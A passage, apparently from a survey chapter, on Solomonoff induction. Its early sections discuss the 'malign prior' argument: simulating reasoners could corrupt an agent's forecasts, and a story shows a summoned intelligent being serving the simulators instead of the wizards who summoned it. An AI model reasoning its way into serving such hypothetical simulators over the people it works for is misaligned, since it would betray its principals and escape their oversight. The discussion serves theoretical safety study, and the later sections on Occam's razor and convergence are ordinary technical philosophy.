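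Another reply to nostalgebraist is that the hypothetical is confused, because an agent can't have the exact mixture. The answer then depends on how the agent approximates the mixture and which programs that approximation includes. This seems right for any actual system, since a rival program can't influence an agent that never considers it.

### Simulations without Solomonoff induction

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, says that Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing" in the argument that the prior is malign. He argues more generally that an agent that thinks it might be in a simulation has to consider what the simulators will do next, however it arrived at that belief.

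A review of Xu's post reaches a similar conclusion through a story. Wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself rather than a milkmaid, and decides that being in a simulation would explain this, because simulators would choose the viewpoint of whoever makes the important decisions. It then serves the simulators instead of the wizards. The reviewer thinks this could happen to any agent that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own actions and observations, and can reason about which simple worlds exist. If so, a speed prior wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

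A commenter answers that it is hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, and that people give more weight to what is in front of them. The reviewer replies that an agent like the one in the story would find the simulation astronomically more likely, because it accounts for a great many bits that the ordinary explanation does not. That reply depends on the simulation having a large lead over the ordinary explanation, which Wyeth's argument about d gives some reason to doubt.

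One objection is that even if a simulation is possible, this doesn't help to predict anything, since simulators could have any values. Wyeth answers that if only one world with simulators had much weight, the mixture would predict according to those simulators' values, and that if several did, their simulators' values might still have something in common.

### What changed Wyeth's mind

Wyeth used to reject the malign-prior argument. He thought that if the mixture gave simulators a high probability, people should take them seriously too, and there would be no attack. He changed his mind somewhat after conversations at a conference, especially with Sam Eisenstat.

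The mixture has no built-in preference for hypotheses in which an agent is computing it. Under the length prior, the observations could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a program needs extra bits to place the sensor on a robot. People don't find that location surprising, because anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it. A program containing simulators who choose only decision-makers needs almost no extra bits to specify the location, so the mixture may give it more probability than a person would.

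Wyeth still has many reservations. The reasoners' world must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a lot of computing power. The agent's world must be computable and preferably simple too, since otherwise the reasoners would have to run far more simulations to include it. The agent must also be able to reason about the reasoners, at least approximately.

He also expects the rival to lose probability over time. If the reasoners intervene only at moments with short descriptions, their opportunities become rarer. At most about two million moments have descriptions of up to 20 bits, which is fewer than one in 400,000 of the first trillion steps. Each time such a moment passes without an intervention, the hypothesis that the reasoners would act at that moment loses its weight. But this can take many years, and the danger may be greatest at important moments early on.

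Wyeth concludes that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed", but guesses that the mixture probably isn't malign in practice. Charlie Steiner titled a 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* Xu concedes that the problem may not matter in the real world because the prior is so hard to compute, but he notes that Christiano has made roughly the same malignity argument about the implicit prior of neural networks.

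### Refusing to cooperate

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that a different decision theory would remove the reasoners' incentive. If an agent would never do what simulators want, they would gain nothing by simulating it, so the agent could conclude that it isn't in their simulation.

Another commenter answers that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory, and those beliefs come from its prior. Nothing marks a malign hypothesis as malign, and the agent's model might just start to predict that most of its available actions lead to disaster. The agent can't ignore that prediction without some other belief about which predictions to trust.

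The first commenter replies that the agent's probability of being in a simulation should depend on how it would act. Calculating this requires a logical counterfactual, an account of what would be different if the agent's decision procedure gave a different result. The commenter admits that nobody has formalised this.

AIXI and Hibbard's agent have fixed rules for choosing actions, so they can't adopt a policy of refusing simulators' requests. Refusal also wouldn't help if the reasoners wanted only to corrupt a forecast and never asked for anything. Xu mentions a broader form of refusal, in which nobody uses a length prior for important decisions and so nobody has a reason to influence one. But the incentive would return if even one civilisation used a length prior for such decisions.

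### The effect on a mixture and on λ(h)

The definitions of the two methods imply that a rival program affects them differently, although the literature on the malign-prior argument mostly concerns mixtures. Suppose an honest program gives light a probability of 0.9 at the next step, a rival that fits the same history gives it 0, and no other program has significant weight.

| Rival's two-part code length | Rival's posterior | Mixture's forecast of light | Forecast from λ(h) |
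|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer than the honest program's | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.90 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 or 0, depending on the tie-break |
| One bit shorter | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0 |

The rival shifts the mixture's forecast in proportion to its posterior weight. It has no effect on λ(h) until it ranks first, and then it determines the whole forecast. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a rival with a posterior weight of 0.001 can change a plan's expected utility under the mixture by at most 0.001. If utility were unbounded, the reasoners could make up for a tiny weight by promising an enormous payoff.

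Spreading a message over many channels helps the reasoners influence the mixture but not λ(h). Suppose 1,024 rival programs give the same false forecast, each with a total five bits longer than the honest program's. Together they have 32 times its weight, so the mixture's forecast of light falls to about 0.03. The honest program is still λ(h) because no single rival has a shorter total, so λ(h)'s forecast of light remains 0.90.

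If the rival forecasts 0 and the next observation is light, that observation eliminates the rival. λ(h) then becomes the best remaining program, which could be another rival that hasn't yet made a false forecast. This lets the agent recover from a bad forecast, but not from an irreversible action it took because of that forecast.

Hibbard's restriction to finite stochastic loop programs doesn't exclude these rivals, because it still allows programs enough memory and running time to simulate a universe. But an exhaustive search is very unlikely to find one. At a million strings a second, listing all strings of up to 128 bits would take about 10^25 years, without running any of them.

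## Whether a preference for short programs can be justified

In the malign-prior argument, reasoners in another world can influence an agent only because the agent's prior gives so much weight to short programs. A designer could try a different prior, so it matters whether there is a good reason to favor short programs.

### The defenders' case

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff's method solves the problem of formalising induction, the step from what one has observed to what one hasn't. In a textbook passage that Sterkenburg quotes, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write more cautiously that the method "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction.

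One argument for the length prior is that it rules out no computable environment, while many ordinary priors rule out some. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, comes from spreading the prior evenly over the infinitely many proportions of lit steps from 0 to 1, so each exact proportion, including 1, has a probability of 0. After 1,000 lit steps in a row, the rule gives a probability of 1,001/1,002 that the next step is lit, but only 1/2 that the next 1,001 steps all are, and 0 that the lamp stays lit forever. No amount of evidence can raise that 0. Under the length prior, "always lit" has a short program and therefore a positive weight, and its probability tends to 1 if the lamp stays lit.

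The length prior also makes Occam's razor precise enough to score ad hoc theories. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre added epicycles, extra circles in the planets' orbits, to match their observations. Each addition adds bits to the theory's description, and a hypothesis that copies the data needs about as many bits as the data. Bayes' theorem alone doesn't determine what weight a newly invented hypothesis H should get, but the length prior gives it 2^-K(H). A scientist can therefore think of H after seeing the evidence and score it on that evidence as if it had been a candidate from the start.

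The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume objected that induction assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that only induction could support this assumption. Rathmanner and Hutter answer with a bound on future errors. After a history h of n observations, the mixture's expected total error from then on is at most

(K(μ|h) + K(n)) ln 2 + a constant,

where K(μ|h) is the length of the shortest program for the true environment μ if that program can use h as data. Suppose an environment shows the same million-bit image over and over. Before the first image, the corresponding bound is based on about a million bits. After it, a program can copy the image from the history, so only a few bits remain. If the future has little to do with the past, K(μ|h) stays high and the bound is weak. The bound doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, but it can't tell an agent how many errors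 to expect either, because the agent doesn't know μ.

Some consequences of the prior are less intuitive. If the lamp has been lit for n steps, the mixture gives darkness at the next step a probability of 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor, because a program that switches at that point must specify n. If 1,000,000 takes 12 bits to describe and 982,093 takes 25, the agent considers darkness roughly 8,000 times as probable after 1,000,000 lit steps as after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by arguing that simple numbers are more often significant in the world. They add that an observer who has lost count would average over these peaks in probability.

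### Deriving the razor from indifference

Rathmanner and Hutter also derive the length prior from the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that we have no reason to tell apart:

1. Assume that some program of at most l bits governs the world, and give each of the 2^l strings of l bits the same probability, 2^-l.
2. A program p that is shorter than l bits ignores the rest of the string, so all 2^(l−|p|) strings that begin with p behave in the same way.
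3. Together, these strings have a probability of 2^(l−|p|) × 2^-l = 2^-|p|.

Among strings of length l = 20, 1,024 start with the 10-bit clock program and 256 start with the 12-bit toggle program, so the clock is four times as probable. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a "fundamental justification for Occam's razor".

But indifference gives different answers depending on which possibilities we treat as equally probable. In their example, someone draws 1,000 balls from an urn of black and white balls, putting each one back. If every possible number of black balls is equally probable, the chance that all 1,000 are black is 1/1,001. If every sequence of colours is equally probable, the chance is 2^-1000, or about 10^-301. They say the length prior approximately avoids such conflicts between different descriptions of the same hypotheses. The prior still depends on the reference machine. On a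 machine where the toggle takes 10 bits and the clock takes 12, the same three steps make the toggle four times as probable as the clock.

A more radical form of indifference treats every possible history as equally probable. The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning methods then do equally well on average. For example, the next three observations of the lamp have eight possible outcomes, and any prediction rule gets an average of 1.5 observations right. Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption behind these theorems absurd, since nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next one is as likely to be white as black. Their argument relies on experience, so it won't persuade anyone who shares Hume's doubt.

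Dominance provides a better answer. The coin program describes a world in which every history is equally probable. If that program is 10 bits long, the mixture's total log loss is at most 10 bits more than that of someone who knew there was no pattern, however long the agent keeps predicting. If there is a pattern, the agent can reduce its loss by a fraction of a bit on every observation. A predictor therefore risks little by looking for patterns, but an agent may risk more because its actions can do permanent damage before it learns anything.

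### The counting argument

Another argument for short programs relies only on the fact that probabilities can't add up to more than 1. As in the proof that λ(h) exists, only finitely many programs can have a weight above any given positive threshold. Under any prior over infinitely many programs, the weight of individual programs must therefore approach zero as their length grows. The programs can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite.

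This argument is correct, but it implies very little. A prior could give a weight of 0.9 to one million-bit program and divide the other 0.1 among the rest. Its weights could also increase with program length up to a million bits and decrease only after that. Every program people ever write might fall in the range where the weights increase. The argument therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer a 10-bit clock to a 12-bit toggle.

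The argument also applies to orderings that have nothing to do with length. However we number the programs, their weights must tend to zero along the list. If this justified a preference for short programs, it would equally justify a preference for programs with low numbers on an arbitrary list.

### What the convergence proof uses

The convergence theorem shows that a predictor with the length prior succeeds, but Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, concludes that the argument from this success to Occam's razor has "no such justificatory force". In his 2026 chapter, he explains that the guarantee comes from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis has a positive weight.

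For example, suppose we swap the weights of the clock and the toggle, so that the toggle gets 2^-10 and the clock 2^-12. The bound on the mixture's extra loss falls from 12 bits to 10 if the toggle is true, and rises from 10 to 12 if the clock is. The mixture converges to the correct forecasts in either case, with either set of weights. Favouring a program makes the mixture converge faster if that program is true and more slowly if another is, whether the favoured program is long or short.

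The usual construction feeds fair coin flips to a universal machine, which is why a program q has a weight of 2^-|q|. Sterkenburg's representation theorem shows that a biased coin gives exactly the same set of predictors, taken over all suitable universal machines. This holds even when the bias favors some longer programs over shorter ones. If the coin produces a 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has a weight of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, while a program of three 0s has a weight of 0.001, so the longer program is about 350 times as probable. The theorem covers any computable source of input bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. It also weakens the derivation from indifference, since the same predictors can be obtained without making the input strings equally probable.

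A defender could answer that −log2 of a program's new weight is also a code length, so the biased coin gives more weight to programs that are short in a different code. Sterkenburg would agree, since every predictor corresponds to some way of assigning code lengths, even one that predicts the lamp will go dark because it has always been lit. So unless we specify the code, every predictor can be said to assign higher probability to simpler histories.

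Rathmanner and Hutter have a better reply, which is that any other reasonable prior gives approximately the same bounds or weaker ones. Suppose a rival prior takes 50 bits to describe and gives the toggle a weight of 2^-5. We can then describe the toggle by describing the rival prior and giving the toggle's five-bit code under it, so the toggle has a program of at most about 55 bits. The length prior's bound is therefore at most about 50 bits worse than the rival's. The same argument works for every prior that a program can compute, so the length prior's bound is never much worse than any of theirs, provided a gap like 50 bits counts as small. But this is dominance again, applied to prior weights instead of forecasts, and it holds on every universal machine, including one on which the toggle is shorter than the clock.

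### Whether computability is an assumption

In his 2016 article, Sterkenburg attributes the method's success to an assumption of "effectiveness" rather than to simplicity. The assumption is roughly that an algorithm could generate the data.

Rathmanner and Hutter consider it a very weak assumption that the environment is computable, because things that follow precise rules are usually computable, and so is every physical system that we know of. But the Church–Turing thesis is about what someone can calculate by following rules. The claim that every physical process is computable is a separate thesis about physics, which Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate. Observation can't settle whether the environment is computable, because every finite history has a program that prints it.

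A short program can describe a fair coin, even though no program could print the results of endless tosses, so randomness isn't a counterexample. A harder case is a coin whose bias is a number that no program can compute. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the mixture still predicts this coin well, although none of its hypotheses is exactly right. Laplace's rule averages over all possible biases, and the average is easy to compute even though most of the biases aren't. After a million tosses, the rule's expected loss is only about 10 bits more than that of someone who knows the bias. If a 100-bit program can compute the rule, the mixture loses at most about 100 bits more than the rule does. In general, if any computable predictor does well in an environment, the mixture does too, even if the environment isn't computable.

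That suggests a way to avoid assuming anything about nature. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. Sterkenburg considers a version of this argument for predictors. People can use only computable methods, so a mixture that does nearly as well as every computable method would be as good as anything they could use. The mixture does this on every sequence, but by Putnam's diagonal argument it isn't computable, so people can't use it. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

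He also asks why anyone who accepts an uncomputable predictor should use the Solomonoff mixture. An average over all computable probability distributions would also converge in every computable environment, and it would never lose probability to programs that stop printing. Its assumption about the data would also be more natural. People included programs that stop printing to bring the mixture closer to being computable, which no longer matters if we accept an uncomputable predictor.

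Hibbard's agent can compute its predictions, but it makes the stronger assumption that a program with fixed memory generates the observations.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the standard replies to two well-known objections are incompatible. The first objection is that the length prior depends on the reference machine, and its defenders reply that predictors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. The second is that the prior is uncomputable, and they reply that a computable approximation can be used instead, but such approximations don't always converge with one another.

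Neth uses Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds to show how the length prior depends on the choice of machine. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it has been observed and is green, or has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, but the next one will be blue if it is grue. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s, so the length prior seems to favour green. In a language with grue-like commands, the second program can be shorter.

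With the exact priors, this difference almost certainly disappears in the long run. For any two Solomonoff priors, each gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it, so anything with positive probability under one also has positive probability under the other. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that, with probability 1, the two priors' forecasts of the whole future converge. Neth applies the theorem to the rescaled priors because it is about ordinary probabilities.

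Computable priors don't have this relationship. By Putnam's argument, each one gives a probability of 0 to some computable sequence, and these sequences can differ between priors. Suppose one approximation contains only the fair coin, while another divides its weight equally between the coin and "always dark". Both count as approximations because, as Sterkenburg has pointed out, any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine. If the lamp stays dark, the first approximation gives darkness a probability of 1/2 at every step, while the second gives it 0.9995 after ten dark steps. By then, the probability that the lamp will stay dark forever is 0 under the first and nearly 1 under the second.

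This example is extreme, but Neth cites a general result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior allows something that another rules out, the first prior must give a positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. In the example, the second approximation initially gives this a probability of 1/2.

We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. They would then converge, but they would all exclude some computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to exclude none. Another reply is that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one, and an approximation is just a tool for calculating with it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, because such an agent seems able to represent and act on only computable priors.

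The dilemma is a problem for anyone who claims that the choice of machine doesn't matter in practice because it doesn't matter in the limit. Neth acknowledges that it isn't a problem for people who already think a prior expresses personal assumptions. The dilemma undermines a guarantee, but it doesn't show that approximations predict badly. Two approximations that both include the lamp's true rule will both learn it, whatever else they contain.

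Rathmanner and Hutter defend Solomonoff induction, though uncomputable, as a "gold standard", like perfect play in chess, which no computer can calculate but chess programs approximate. Every chess position has one correct value under perfect play, so good programs all approximate the same thing. The comparison only partly works because Solomonoff induction has a different standard for every universal machine, and nothing in its theory determines which one to approximate.

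### Random sequences that the mixture never learns

The convergence theorem allows exceptions with a total probability of 0. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, shows that some of these exceptions look ordinary, unlike a fair coin that lands heads forever.

A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a given source if it passes every algorithmic test for being a typical output of that source. For a fair coin, one such test checks that the frequency of heads approaches one half. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik proved in 2007 that some universal mixture fails to converge on some sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. In 2015 Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed that every universal mixture fails to converge on some such sequence.

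Saarinen extends both results from the fair coin to any computable source that keeps the probability of the next bit between ε and 1 − ε, for some fixed ε above 0. He builds the sequence one bit at a time. The next bit is 0 if the mixture M gives the sequence extended with a 0 no more probability than the source μ does, and 1 otherwise. M's probability for the sequence therefore never exceeds μ's, which is enough to make the sequence random for μ.

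In the version that covers every mixture, the mixture fails because its forecasts of 0 and 1 fall short of adding up to 1 by at least a fixed amount at infinitely many steps, while the true probabilities always add up to 1. The proof therefore doesn't show that forecasts rescaled to add up to 1 fail.

These results rule out a stronger theorem, that the mixture converges on every sequence typical of its source. They matter less in practice, because the source has probability 0 of producing a sequence on which the mixture fails. No program can generate one either, since a computable sequence can't be random for a source of this kind. Saarinen calls these sequences adversarial and suggests a separate standard, "practical optimality", for methods that do nearly as well as any other on a wide range of useful tasks. He thinks approximations of Solomonoff's predictor might meet it where nobody is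 trying to fool them. Showing this would take evidence from the tasks themselves, since approximations lose the guarantee of convergence.

### Prediction, truth and explanation

People who defend a preference for short programs may be claiming that short programs predict well, that the shortest one is true, or that the shortest one explains the data. The evidence differs considerably from claim to claim.

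Most of the theorems are about prediction, and the strongest concern the mixture. They show that an agent learns quickly if the true environment has a short program and may learn slowly if it has only long ones. They don't show that short programs usually predict better than long ones that fit equally well. The known bound for a single program is exponentially weaker than the bound for the mixture, and noise can mislead an agent that keeps the shortest deterministic program.

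Hibbard's Propositions 4.2 and 4.3 give conditions under which λ(h) is probably the true program, but they assume that the true program is a candidate and that observations can distinguish it from the other candidates. Programs like overlay and overwrite make the same predictions, so no observation could show that choosing the shorter one was right. To call the shorter program more probable, we have to assume that environments occur about as often as coin flips would produce their programs on our chosen machine, and nobody has evidence for that.

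Rathmanner and Hutter don't need this assumption. They write that, for purely practical purposes, only predictions matter, and that people often revise or overturn their models anyway. This view doesn't work for Hibbard's agent, because the agent's goal refers to a variable inside the program.

None of these theorems defines explanation, so none proves that short programs explain their data. The nearest result is that copying data into a hypothesis makes it longer, which counts against a recording of the lamp. But a short program can explain very little. The sensor program predicts the lamp without representing the wiring that makes it light, yet it has a far higher prior probability than the world program, which does represent the wiring. Shortening a program can also make it less useful for understanding new cases, as Baek and colleagues found when they penalised length too strongly.
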